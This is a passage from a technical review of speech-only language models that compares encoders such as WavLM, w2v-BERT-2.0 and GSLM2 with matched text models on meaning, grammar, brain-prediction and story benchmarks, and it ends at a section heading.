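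*SpeechGLUE* (Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues, 2023) used harder tasks. It converted GLUE, a standard collection of language tests for text models, into speech using a single synthetic voice. Several of the tasks require inference. In MNLI, for example, the system must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A dog is asleep on the porch" (an invented example), "An animal is resting" follows, "The dog is barking" contradicts it, and "The dog is old" does neither.

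Each speech encoder and text model was kept frozen, and a small classifier was trained on its vectors. The baselines included vectors for the phonemes of each sentence, computed without context.

| Task | Guessing | Phonemes only | WavLM Large | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (correlation × 100) | 0 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 51.4 |
| Is the film review positive? | 50.9% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 90.3% |
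| How similar are two sentences? (correlation × 100) | 0 | 15.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | 35.4% | 37.6% | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 50.5% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (RTE, a small set) | 52.7% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 53.4% |

WavLM Large was the best speech encoder, and its improvement over guessing on MNLI was about four fifths of BERT's. It trained on 94,000 hours of speech, while BERT's training text, more than three billion words, would take about 400,000 hours to speak, according to an estimate cited by Krahn and Fosler-Lussier. WavLM's tie with BERT on RTE is uninformative because BERT did no better than guessing.

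The MNLI result is more impressive than the intent scores because the classifier can't compare the two sentences itself. It processes each moment of the recording separately, averages the results over the whole recording and predicts an answer from that average. Any comparison therefore has to take place inside the frozen encoder.

But a system can do fairly well on MNLI without comparing the two sentences. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", and text classifiers that read only the second sentence get a little over half of the pairs right. The score of 63.8% is clearly above that.

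Some of the remaining ten points or so could come from detecting repeated words, since a sentence that shares most of its words with another is more likely to follow from it. With one synthetic voice, a repeated word sounds nearly the same each time, so an encoder could detect the repetition without information about the word's meaning. Ashihara and colleagues did not test a bag-of-words model or a count of shared words, which would have shown how well such cues work alone.

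Encoder size mattered a great deal. A smaller WavLM trained on the same 94,000 hours scored 49.2% on MNLI, no better than the classifiers that read only the second sentence. So any evidence that speech encoders learn to relate one sentence to another comes from the large ones.

Ersoy and colleagues also trained the whole network on examples labelled for sentiment. HuBERT then came close to BERT on positive sentences (93.3% against 95.0%) but not on negative ones (87.5% against 93.2%). They suggest that speech conveys sentiment through intonation, which is harder to separate out. That seems unlikely to be the main reason here, because a synthesiser produced the speech from written text. Negative reviews may depend more on combinations of words, such as "not remotely funny", which would be harder for a model that mostly recognises single words.

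A follow-up study shows that a good score may depend little on what the encoder learned about meaning. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Linguistic Capabilities of a Self-Supervised Speech Model Through Cross-Lingual Benchmark*, added a Japanese version of the tasks and found that some English encoders outperformed Japanese ones on it. The English encoders had no way of learning what Japanese words mean before the test, so they must have supplied good descriptions of the sounds, and the classifier learned from the labelled Japanese examples which sounds went with which answers.

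### Matching a recording to its sentence in another language

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier did without categories and labels. They tested whether an encoder's vector for a spoken sentence contains enough information to find the sentence's translation, using nine encoders trained without transcripts and 76 languages. For a recording in Turkish, say, the procedure goes like this:

1. The frozen encoder processes the recording, and the researchers average its vectors over time to get a single vector $\bar h$.
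2. After a normalisation step, a linear map turns this into $z = W\bar h + b$. The vector $z$ lies in the space of SONAR, a text encoder that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language.
3. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that $z$ lands near SONAR's vector for the English version of the sentence and away from the vectors for other sentences.
4. For a new Turkish recording, the answer is correct if the nearest English sentence in the test set is the right one.

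Krahn and Fosler-Lussier took their main recordings from 40 languages in FLEURS, a collection in which several speakers of each language read translations of the same Wikipedia sentences. The test set has 350 sentences, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Standard acoustic measurements scored 0.44%, a WavLM with random weights scored 0.38%, and matching recordings to sentences by length scored 0.63%.

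Trained encoders did far better. The table gives the average accuracy over the 39 languages other than English. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier leave out English because the map could match English speech to English words without translating.

| Encoder | Parameters | Map trained on the same language | One map trained on all languages | Map trained on all the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2v-BERT-2.0 | 580 million | 35.5% | 47.4% | 32.6% |
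| XEUS | 577 million | 32.6% | 26.8% | 14.7% |
| MMS-1B | 965 million | 26.1% | 30.5% | 15.4% |
| OmniASR-3B | 3.0 billion | 18.9% | 23.9% | 19.9% |
| WavLM Base+ (English only) | 95 million | 12.5% | 10.1% | 7.9% |

These averages hide large differences between languages. The strongest encoders exceeded 75% for several languages with plenty of recorded speech, but accuracy fell steeply for languages with less. Increasing OmniASR from 300 million to 7 billion parameters widened the gap, raising accuracy from 14% to 68% for the languages with the most recorded speech but only from 6% to 12% for those with the least.

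w2v-BERT-2.0 beat the OmniASR encoder with 7 billion parameters, so size alone did not decide the ranking. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier suggest that the reason is its training, which combines the methods of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but the encoders differ in too many other ways to be sure. Much of the extra size of the big OmniASR models also went unused on this task, since the best layer moved only from the 14th to the 28th as depth grew from 24 layers to 128.

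How the researchers combined the vectors mattered about as much as the choice of encoder. Replacing a plain average with a weighted one, in which a small learned component sets how much each moment counts, raised MMS-1B from 26% to 44% and w2v-BERT-2.0 from 36% to 52%. So the useful information is concentrated in certain moments of a recording. Those moments might hold a summary of the sentence, or just the words that identify its subject.

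Names are an obvious shortcut, because "Brazil" sounds much the same in many languages. The researchers tested for this, using maps trained on other languages, by replacing every name in the English sentences with a general phrase such as "the place", and separately by keeping only the names. On sentences that contained names, w2v-BERT-2.0 fell from 40% to 33% without them and scored 10% on the names alone. OmniASR-7B fell from 41% to 31% and scored 16% on names alone. Names therefore can't explain the best results, but they do explain much of the success of the weaker encoders, which fell to between 7% and 14% without names, close to the English-only WavLM at 6%.

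The second set of recordings was the New Testament in 48 languages, with a single reader for each. XEUS's score rose from 33% to 60%, and even the English-only WavLM's rose from 13% to 48%. A map trained on one reader can learn how that voice pronounces particular words, which is much easier than learning how many voices do. Maps that had to work across languages, and therefore across readers, did poorly. The two collections also differ in subject, so the single voice may not explain the whole rise. Still, a score of 48% for an encoder that had never processed the language is a strong reason to avoid single-speaker recordings like SpeechGLUE's, which use one synthetic voice.

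### Whether the map finds meaning or supplies it

SONAR learned from text, and its vectors are full of information about meaning. A map trained to reach them could add meaning that the speech encoder lacks. To see how, suppose that the encoder's average vector records only which words the speaker said:

$$\bar h \approx \sum_w c_w v_w$$

Here $v_w$ stands for the sound of word $w$, and $c_w$ for how much of the recording it takes up. Leaving out the normalisation step, the map then gives

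$$W\bar h \approx \sum_w c_w\, W v_w.$$

Training can choose $W$ so that $W v_w$ for the Turkish word "köpek" points to the part of SONAR's space that contains sentences about dogs. The map would then work as a small bilingual dictionary, and the encoder would only have made the word recognisable.

A linear map can store only a limited dictionary. Once its outputs are set for as many independent word vectors as the vectors have dimensions (1,024 for w2v-BERT-2.0), its outputs for all other words are determined. But picking the right sentence out of 350 may take only rough meanings for a few hundred words, so this limit doesn't rule out the dictionary explanation. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier also forced the map through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, to leave less room for memorised links between sounds and words, and it kept most of its accuracy.

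The English-only WavLM shows that the map supplies some meaning. The encoder had learned nothing about Turkish or Thai, yet it reached 12.5% with a map trained on the language being tested. That makes 12.5% a more sensible floor for the other encoders than the 0.4% from random weights. Even the margin above that floor does not come entirely from meaning in the encoder. An encoder trained on Turkish speech probably also represents the sounds of Turkish words more clearly, which makes it easier for the map to tell the words apart.

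Testing the map on a language it wasn't trained on gives much stronger evidence, because a map trained without Turkish can't contain a Turkish dictionary. For it to work on Turkish, the encoder has to represent "köpek" in something like the way it represents "dog" or "Hund". OmniASR-7B averaged 33.2% in this setting, slightly better than the 30.4% it got with maps trained on each language itself.

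The comparison is uneven because the maps for unseen languages were trained on about 103,000 recordings and each single-language map on about 2,600. When the maps for unseen languages were trained on 2,600 recordings drawn from all the other languages, their accuracy was 14.8%. But the amount of training data can't explain why a map works at all on a language it wasn't trained on.

Shared vocabulary can explain part of this transfer. Maps transferred well between Hindi and Urdu and between Lao and Thai, and badly from English to Hindi, as they would if they relied on words that sound alike. However, maps from languages with a lot of recorded speech generally transferred better, whether or not those languages were related to the target. Replacing names removed one kind of shared word but left international ones such as "virus" and "hotel", and the researchers acknowledge that other cues from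 individual words may contribute. A control that runs the same test on phonetic transcriptions, without a speech encoder, could measure how much these words and cues contribute.

Until someone does that, the performance of w2v-BERT-2.0 and OmniASR-7B on unseen languages is probably the best evidence that training on audio alone can organise speech partly by meaning. This evidence applies only to some encoders. XEUS did nearly as well as w2v-BERT-2.0 with single-language maps but fell to 14.7% on unseen languages, as one would expect if its vectors identified words clearly in each language without placing translations near each other.

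Encoders trained without transcripts could also improve a lot. With single-language maps, OmniASR-7B's score rose from 30% to 76% after further training on transcribed speech. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier leave open how much of the gain reflects meaning that the original encoder lacked, and how much reflects meaning that it had but a linear map couldn't extract.

### Predicting the brain activity of listeners

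Brain recordings can also help test whether an encoder represents meaning. Researchers fit a linear map from a model's vectors to a person's brain activity during a story, then measure how well the map predicts activity during a part of the story not used for fitting. Some brain regions process sound, while others, often called late language regions, respond to both spoken and written language. If an encoder's vectors predict activity in the late regions, and sound alone doesn't explain the prediction, the vectors probably contain some information about meaning.

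*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans of six people who had read and listened to the same stories. The researchers subtracted simple features, such as the number of phonemes and the energy in each frequency band, from the models' vectors, much as Huo and Dunbar removed phonemes. Before this, both text and speech models predicted activity in the late language regions well, though the text models were clearly better. Afterward, the text models kept most of their accuracy, while the speech models fell to chance. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of context made no difference.

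The study included only two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Whisper was trained on transcripts, so if it also lacked meaning, the absence of text can't be the only explanation. The main results average over all the layers of each model, which could hide meaning that only a few layers represent. The speech and text models also differed in training data and objectives, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge.

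Newer work with larger models did find some meaning. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. They described each word by its sound, its grammar and its meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about the word, with and without the words before it. They then measured how much of the brain activity each description could explain, and how much of that HuBERT, WavLM or Whisper could also explain.

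These simple descriptions also predicted most of what the encoders predicted, over 95% in the earliest layers and more than 75% in the last. But in a part of the brain involved in word meaning, the encoders also explained some of the activity that only the GPT-4 answers had explained. This share grew with encoder size and, for HuBERT and WavLM, with context length up to about five seconds.

The controls may not have ruled out word recognition. They included a spectrogram in 25-millisecond steps, which preserves the order of sounds, and counts of the phonemes and parts of speech in each half-second. None identified the words, and a linear map can't easily recover them from a spectrogram. So an encoder that only distinguished words could explain some of the same activity as the GPT-4 answers without representing meaning. The gain from longer context suggests that encoders represent more than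 isolated word forms, although context also helps to identify words.

*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* found that they mostly do in the auditory cortex, where contextual information shared by wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2 explained most of the predictable activity. This shared information may not be meaning. Oota and colleagues found that simple features, such as the number of letters, accounted for almost all of the text models' success at predicting activity in early auditory regions.

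*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) measures intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. In text models, the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension also represent grammar and meaning best. Cheng and colleagues found that these layers also predict brain activity best. Across the layers of text models, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrode recordings. For speech models, it was only 0.40 and 0.29.

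The weaker relationship comes partly from one small encoder. The correlation with brain scans was −0.14 for WavLM Base+ and 0.90 for the larger WavLM. Cheng and colleagues found that the Base+ predictions relied on low-level similarity to the auditory cortex, which is consistent with Oota and colleagues' work. Intrinsic dimension doesn't identify which features a layer represents, so this is indirect evidence of meaning. It is consistent with the findings of SpeechGLUE and of Shimizu and colleagues that larger encoders represent more information beyond sound.

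Several groups have also trained encoders to predict brain scans directly. Cheng and colleagues did this with WavLM Base+, and its vectors then contained more information about meaning. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) found that tuning made the later layers better at predicting language regions and worse at predicting regions that process sound. Earlier, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, reported that tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder relied less on low-level features and did better on tasks that depend on meaning. Some of those tasks are doubtful tests of meaning, such as predicting phonemes, which was one of the two tasks that Moussa and colleagues expected to benefit most.

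Tuning on brain scans raises the same problem as SONAR. The people scanned understood the stories, so their scans could supply meaning that the encoder lacked. As a control, Moussa and colleagues trained the encoders further on audio of the same stories without the brain scans, and results on the tasks stayed about the same.

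## Grammar, word and story tests against a text model trained on the same material

Tests of a speech-only language model are harder than tests of an encoder, because the model must score "dogs eat meat" above "dogs eats meat" without a probe. Higuchi and colleagues' GSLM2 has matched text controls at every size, so it allows one of the fairest comparisons of behaviour so far.

### From SpidR to SpidR 2.0

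GSLM2's encoder, SpidR 2.0, is a revision of SpidR, which Poli and colleagues designed to produce units for language models. SpidR's teacher and student networks each have 12 transformer layers. Each of the teacher's last eight layers has a table of 256 reference vectors, and a frame's code at that layer is the index of the nearest vector. The student receives the recording with roughly 43% of its frames hidden and predicts, at each of its own last eight layers, the codes the teacher assigned at the same layer.

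DinoSR, an earlier encoder, predicted all eight sets of codes from the student's last layer. Its tables tended to collapse, with most frames assigned to a few codes. Predicting each set from the student's matching layer made training much more stable.

Poli and colleagues measured how much the encoder matters by training the same 125-million-parameter language model on 6,000 hours of audiobooks, each time with 256 units from a different encoder.

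| Source of the units | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | tSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 62.3% | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| HuBERT | 65.5% | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| WavLM Base | 69.7% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| SpidR | 71.9% | 59.5% | 70.5% |

In the wav2vec 2.0 row, a language model trained on the encoder's units barely beats guessing on grammar, yet Orhan and colleagues' probes recovered sentence trees from the same encoder almost as well as from a text model. Either clustering the encoder's output into units discards most of the tree information, or the language model can't use it.

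SpidR 2.0 replaces the tables with a small prediction head at each of the eight layers. The student and the teacher share the head, which turns a frame's vector into probabilities over 256 codes. The codes therefore improve along with the network. The risk is that the network finds a lazy solution, such as giving every frame the same code or spreading every frame evenly over all the codes. An extra term in the loss discourages both:

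$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mu\,\mathbb{E}_t[H(p_t)] - \lambda\,H(\mathbb{E}_t[p_t])$$

Here $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution over codes at frame $t$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. The first part penalises spread-out distributions for single frames, and the second rewards using many different codes across a batch. Higuchi and colleagues cut $\lambda$ to a hundredth of its starting value after 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, and the network then gradually used fewer codes.

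At layer 7, the best single layer for language modelling, SpidR 2.0 uses about 128 codes, and a unit lasts 66 milliseconds on average. This is closer to the average phoneme length in the same recordings, 82 milliseconds, than SpidR's units, which last about 40. A language model also scored higher on sBLIMP with the learned codes (65.6%) than with k-means clusters (62.6%), using the same layer and number of units.

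### Predicting six streams at once

GSLM2's language model reads the codes from layers 5 to 10 in parallel. At each position it looks up a vector for each of the six codes, averages the six vectors, and passes the average to an ordinary transformer. Six output heads then each predict the next code in one stream. An additional small network, used only to generate speech, predicts the six codes one after another so that they fit together.

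Adding streams does not help by itself. Higuchi and colleagues trained a version on 6,000 hours of speech, with the six heads learning only to predict the correct next code. It scored 68.5% on sWUGGY, 57.3% on sBLIMP and 70.1% on tSC, below the single-stream model's 73.9%, 65.1% and 74.7%.

The full model avoids this with a form of self-distillation. The same transformer is also trained on one stream at a time, with repeats removed, and its six-stream predictions are pushed towards its single-stream predictions at the points where that stream changes. This model scored 76.3%, 67.2% and 78.9%. The extra training probably helps because, for any one of the six streams, many positions mark only a change in another stream, and predicting that a code will stay the same teaches the model little about language.

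Another control tested whether the layers contribute different information. A model given six copies of layer 7 scored 73.7%, 65.3% and 74.4%, about the same as a model given one copy. The gain from using several layers therefore depends on the differences between them.

The score that GSLM2 gives a recording is

$$s = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{l=5}^{10} \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{u \in C_l} \log p_l(q_{l,u} \mid \text{all earlier positions})$$

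where $C_l$ is the set of positions at which stream $l$ changes (including the first), $n_l$ is the number of them, and $q_{l,u}$ is the stream's code at position $u$. This isn't the log-probability of the recording. The six codes at a position are closely related, and the formula treats them as six separate opinions. Pooling the opinions helps on words and grammar: the best single stream scores 72.8% on sWUGGY and 65.2% on sBLIMP, against 76.3% and 67.2% for all six. On tSC, one stream alone does slightly better than the six together.

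A text control gives only one score per sentence. Averaging several text models, each with a different tokeniser, might improve its test results too, so the comparison slightly favours GSLM2.

### The results on audiobooks

The text controls use the same transformer design as the speech models and have almost the same number of parameters (1.23 billion for both at the largest size). However, the speech encoder was trained on a separate 960 hours of audiobooks, and the text controls had no equivalent. This extra data hardly matters compared with a 60,000-hour training set, but it is larger than the whole training set of the smallest language models.

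All the figures below are percentages, and 50% is chance. The last three columns are the parts of LongTail-Swap.

| Training data and size | Model | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | tSC | sSC | WordSwap | InflectionSwap | AgreementSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours, 90 million parameters | Text control | 73.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 62.2 |
| | SpidR | 67.4 | 54.2 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 57.9 | 54.2 |
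| | SpidR 2.0, one stream | 69.2 | 57.7 | 68.1 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| | GSLM2 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| 6,000 hours, 300 million | Text control | 79.5 | 66.8 | 84.8 | 52.2 | 80.1 | 90.9 | 79.1 |
| | SpidR | 71.1 | 59.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| | SpidR 2.0, one stream | 73.9 | 65.1 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.9 |
| | GSLM2 | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
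| 60,000 hours, 1.2 billion | Text control | 83.8 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 | 87.3 | 94.2 | 85.4 |
| | SpidR | 73.9 | 62.4 | 75.1 | 52.8 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| | SpidR 2.0, one stream | 76.7 | 69.6 | 81.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 66.6 |
| | GSLM2 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 69.9 |

GSLM2 and the text control perform about equally well on sBLIMP at the two larger sizes, where the differences of 0.4 and 0.3 points are too small to be meaningful. When Higuchi and colleagues retrained a small single-stream version from different random starting points, its sBLIMP score varied with a standard deviation of about one point. Most of this variation came from retraining the encoder rather than the language model, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence if a study trains only one encoder.

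The gaps on the other tests are much larger. At 60,000 hours, GSLM2 trails the text control by 4.5 points on sWUGGY and 4.7 on tSC. The sWUGGY gap also widens with size, from 1.9 to 3.2 and then 4.5 points, although part of the text control's success on that test comes from its tokeniser.

WordSwap is the most direct test of whether speech-only models learn meaning, since the swaps cancel out any general preference for one word over another. GSLM2 gets 79.5% of the comparisons right, 7.8 points below the text control. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models learn only the sound patterns of words. It shows that a language model can learn which words belong together even when its units are close to the length of a single speech sound. This doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, who measured distances between an encoder's vectors.

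The skill may be fairly shallow, since knowing that cats and mats tend to occur together would be enough to answer many items. Surprisingly, GSLM2 is furthest behind the text control on word endings and agreement. It gets 21.5% of the InflectionSwap comparisons wrong, nearly four times the control's 5.8%, and makes about twice as many errors as the control on AgreementSwap.

### Why two grammar tests disagree

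sBLIMP suggests that GSLM2 has caught up on grammar, and LongTail-Swap suggests that it is a long way behind. An obvious suspect is the rare words in LongTail-Swap. The score for each part is an average over groups of words of similar frequency, so words that occur once in the training material count as much as the group of words that occur more than 512 times. Text models struggle with rare words too. Algayres and colleagues tested 16 text models from BabyLM, a competition to learn from small amounts of text, and found that they did poorly on rare words and that designs differed more on these than on common ones.

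But rare words don't explain GSLM2's deficit. When Higuchi and colleagues split the results by frequency, the gap between GSLM2 and the text control on InflectionSwap was large for common and rare words alike. On AgreementSwap at 6,000 and 60,000 hours, the text control scored higher in every frequency group. So GSLM2 has trouble with the endings of words that appear hundreds of times in its training data.

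A better explanation is that sBLIMP averages over 63 types of contrast, many of which have little to do with word endings, such as "What dentist is Angela working with?" against "What is Angela working with dentist?". The text control scores 94.2% on InflectionSwap and 85.4% on AgreementSwap but only 71.5% on sBLIMP, so it has probably learned little about many of these other constructions. A speech model can't fall far behind the text control on constructions that the text control hasn't learned.

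Synthetic speech may hide the remaining gap between GSLM2 and the text model. GSLM2 could be using accidental cues in sBLIMP's recordings, such as the spelled-out "WHO". These cues probably account for part of the 4.2 points that the text control gained from reading transcripts. For example, if a quarter of sBLIMP's pairs test agreement and word forms, and GSLM2 trails by 15 points on those and is level on the rest, it should be about four points behind overall. Cues worth about four points would then be enough to produce a tie.

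This arithmetic is only rough. sBLIMP labels each pair by type, so researchers could easily check the result by comparing the two models on the agreement pairs alone, leaving out the types with faulty recordings. Higuchi and colleagues report only the overall average, but they say their spoken LongTail-Swap is less affected by these faults and has far more pairs on inflection and agreement.

LongTail-Swap has biases of its own, though, and some of them favour text:

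- A large language model filtered the sentences, which removes ambiguous items but also selects items that a text model finds easy.
- The text control's tokeniser has only 4,096 pieces, so it probably splits many rarer words and leaves endings such as "-ing" or "-s" as separate tokens. The text model can then learn about an ending from thousands of words at once. In speech, the ending runs into whatever sound comes next.
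- The synthesiser read each sentence separately, in a single voice. The correct and incorrect versions may therefore differ slightly even in the words they share. Those differences add noise to an average over dozens of units, only one or two of which carry the ending.

Some contrasts may also be hard to hear. For example, a quick speaker may merge the two *t* sounds in "walked to", making it sound like "walk to". Higuchi and colleagues describe a filter for inaudible contrasts only for their French and German tests. Other errors are easy to hear, such as "He couldn't sleeping last night", which has one more syllable than the correct sentence.

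They also transcribed the LongTail-Swap recordings with Whisper and gave the transcripts to a text model. On WordSwap, this combination scored 80.5%, against 80.1% for the text control on the true text. The recordings are therefore clear enough to understand, so poor synthesis doesn't explain GSLM2's lower score of 75.6% at that size. On inflection and agreement, the combination did worse than GSLM2, partly because Whisper altered the ungrammatical sentences. That result is weak evidence about how audible the endings are, but it suggests that a model working directly on speech keeps some grammatical detail that a speech recogniser loses.

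As on LongTail-Swap, the text model did better than the speech model on the French and German tests. With 6,000 hours of European Parliament recordings as training material, the text control scored 95.0% on the French grammar pairs and GSLM2 scored 69.4%. In German, the scores were 88.9% and 72.3%. Most of the pairs test subject-verb agreement. The tests leave out inaudible contrasts and use six voices, which deals with two of the main objections to the English test.

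Speech-only models therefore probably lag well behind on agreement and inflection, and the sBLIMP tie is misleading on this point. How far they lag is less certain, given the biases in LongTail-Swap. A weakness in agreement also fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that wav2vec 2.0 represents the plural ending of a noun and the singular ending of a verb in nearly the same way. If SpidR 2.0's codes do the same, the language model has to use context to tell the two endings apart.

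### Whether any of these models can follow a story

The harder story test, sSC, is the only test of inference here, but at these sizes it can't show a gap between the speech and text models because the text control has barely learned the task. The control's score fell from 53.4% to 52.2% with ten times as much text and a model three times as large. Its best score was 54.6%, about what a model would get by solving 9% of the stories and guessing on the rest.

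The sampling error of a score based on 1,871 stories is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1871}} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The text control's 52.2% at 6,000 hours is less than two such errors above chance, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Neither is GSLM2's 52.0% at 600 hours.

At 60,000 hours, GSLM2 beat the text control by three points (57.6% against 54.6%), which Higuchi and colleagues call a notable lead. The sampling error of the difference is about 1.6 points if the two models make their mistakes independently, so two equally good models would differ by at least three points about 6% of the time. Retraining the small single-stream model also moved its sSC scores by about 1.1 points. If this applies to GSLM2, the chance of such a difference rises to about 12%. The lead could be real, but this result is weak evidence for it.

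There is better evidence that speech-only models have learned something about these stories. At 60,000 hours, GSLM2 and the single-stream SpidR 2.0 model scored 57.6% and 56.2%, both above 50% and significantly better than SpidR. The difference between the two was not significant.

A larger test, with around 10,000 stories, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Researchers would also need easier inferences or larger models so that the text control can do the task.

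### Letting the models speak

Choosing between two recordings doesn't show whether a model can produce a sensible sentence, so Higuchi and colleagues also tested how the models continued recordings. They gave each speech model roughly the first three seconds of 1,024 audiobook clips and had it continue each one for up to ten seconds. A vocoder turned the units into sound, and a speech recogniser transcribed it. They then used a separate text model, Llama 3.2, to measure the perplexity of the transcript given the opening words. Another language model, Prometheus 2, rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for fit and coherence. The text controls continued the written openings in text.

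The results depend heavily on a setting called temperature. If a model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it picks that option with a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$. A low temperature makes the model stick to its most probable options, so its output is safe and sometimes repetitive. Higuchi and colleagues first tuned each model's temperature until its continuations repeated words about as often as the real ones, and then repeated the test at two fixed temperatures. These are the results for the models trained on 60,000 hours:

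| Model | Tuned: perplexity | Tuned: rating | Temperature 1.0: perplexity | Temperature 1.0: rating | Temperature 0.8: perplexity | Temperature 0.8: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 172.7 | 2.87 | 66.2 | 3.27 | 30.3 | 3.51 |
| SpidR | 259.4 | 2.78 | 67.7 | 3.53 | 45.8 | 3.65 |
| SpidR 2.0, one stream | 247.4 | 2.89 | 63.6 | 3.55 | 40.7 | 3.66 |
| GSLM2 | 189.1 | 3.05 | 51.1 | 3.60 | 40.6 | 3.59 |

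GSLM2 gets a higher rating than the text control in all three cases, but it has lower perplexity only at temperature 1.0. The real continuations have a rating of 4.55 and a perplexity of about 55, measured on their original text. At temperature 0.8, every model has a lower perplexity than the real speech. This can't mean that the models' continuations are better, because predictable text has low perplexity.

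At 0.8, SpidR is rated slightly above GSLM2, although it scores 9.4 points lower on both sBLIMP and tSC. Ratings that don't separate two models so far apart on the paired tests can't show much about the difference between speech and text.

The comparison with text is also uneven because the speech models' output goes through a vocoder and a recogniser, each of which can introduce errors. When the researchers rebuilt real recordings from GSLM2's units, the recogniser got 2.0% of the words wrong, compared with 1.1% for the originals. The recogniser can also help the speech models, because it may turn garbled sound into the nearest real word, whereas nothing corrects the text control's mistakes.

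The text control also seems to have received unfamiliar prompts, because the reference transcripts of these clips have no capitals or punctuation, while its training transcripts have both. The models' temperature settings are also not directly comparable. GSLM2's tuned value was 1.59, but it used that value only for the first of its six streams and lowered it steadily to half for the last. Its average was about 1.19, almost the same as the text control's 1.20.

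Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the ratings favour speech models because these build each word from many small units, and so keep neighbouring words coherent. This is plausible, since one unlucky choice can put a wrong word in a text model's output but may only blur a sound in a speech model's. The tests show that a model trained on sound alone can continue a recording for several seconds with a transcript that a language model rates as moderately coherent, but they don't show that GSLM2 speaks better than its text control writes.

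### Earlier speech-only systems

GSLM2 scores well above earlier systems that learned without text. The table includes SyllableLM, which uses units about the length of a syllable, and a model that Cuervo and Marxer trained to study scaling. It leaves out models that started from a text model's weights or trained on text.

| System | Parameters | Hours of speech | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | tSC | sSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
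| GSLM (Lakhotia and colleagues) | 100 million | 6,000 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| AudioLM | 300 million | 60,000 | 71.5 | 64.7 | – | – |
| Cuervo and Marxer | 823 million | 160,000 | – | 61.3 | 75.4 | – |
| Moshi, speech-only version | 7 billion | 7 million | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| SyllableLM | 300 million | 60,000 | 72.2 | 63.7 | 75.4 | – |
| ZeroSyl | 125 million | 6,000 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 68.1 | – |
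| WavSLM | 305 million | 60,000 | 63.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 | – |
| GSLM2 | 300 million | 6,000 | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 52.5 |
| GSLM2 | 1.2 billion | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |

The larger GSLM2 in the table beats Moshi on all four tests, with about a sixth of the parameters and trained on less than a hundredth as much speech. Moshi's codes also have to preserve the speaker's voice and the background sound, so much of its language model's training goes toward predicting details that these tests don't measure.

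*WavSLM* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2026) is a smaller example of the same trade-off. It puts voice and language into a single stream of codes and turns the upper layers of WavLM into a language model. The model scores 86.0% at detecting when the speaker changes partway through a recording, but only 54.6% on sBLIMP.

Shorter sequences don't close the gap with text models either. *ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026) treats peaks in the length of WavLM's vectors as syllable boundaries and clusters the stretches between them. This produces 4.35 units per second, almost exactly the rate of the matched controls' text tokens. With 6,000 and 60,000 hours of training speech, ZeroSyl does better than SpidR on grammar but worse on telling real words from invented ones. On tSC it scores 68.1% after 6,000 hours, far below the 84.8% of the text control that Higuchi and colleagues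 trained on the same amount of speech, although that control is more than twice as large.

The scores in the table come from different papers, so the rankings are less reliable than those between GSLM2 and its own controls. ZeroSyl's word and grammar scores, for instance, are for the development items, not the final test items. The scoring rules may differ too. GSLM2's sWUGGY score drops from 76.3% to 66.7% when the researchers score recordings with the network that normally generates speech and count every position, even where a stream's code repeats. The repeats probably cause part of this drop, so a system whose researchers scored every position could look worse than it is. Rescoring the earlier models by counting only the positions where the code changes would show how much of GSLM2's lead comes from its units and its training.

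## Whether the gap closes with more data and computation

GSLM2 and its text controls both improve with more training data, so their scores at one size don't show whether the speech model is catching up. If the gap narrows as both scale up, a speech-only model could match a text model given enough recordings. If the gap widens, more speech will still help, but progress will depend mainly on better designs.

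### Measuring the gap in hours

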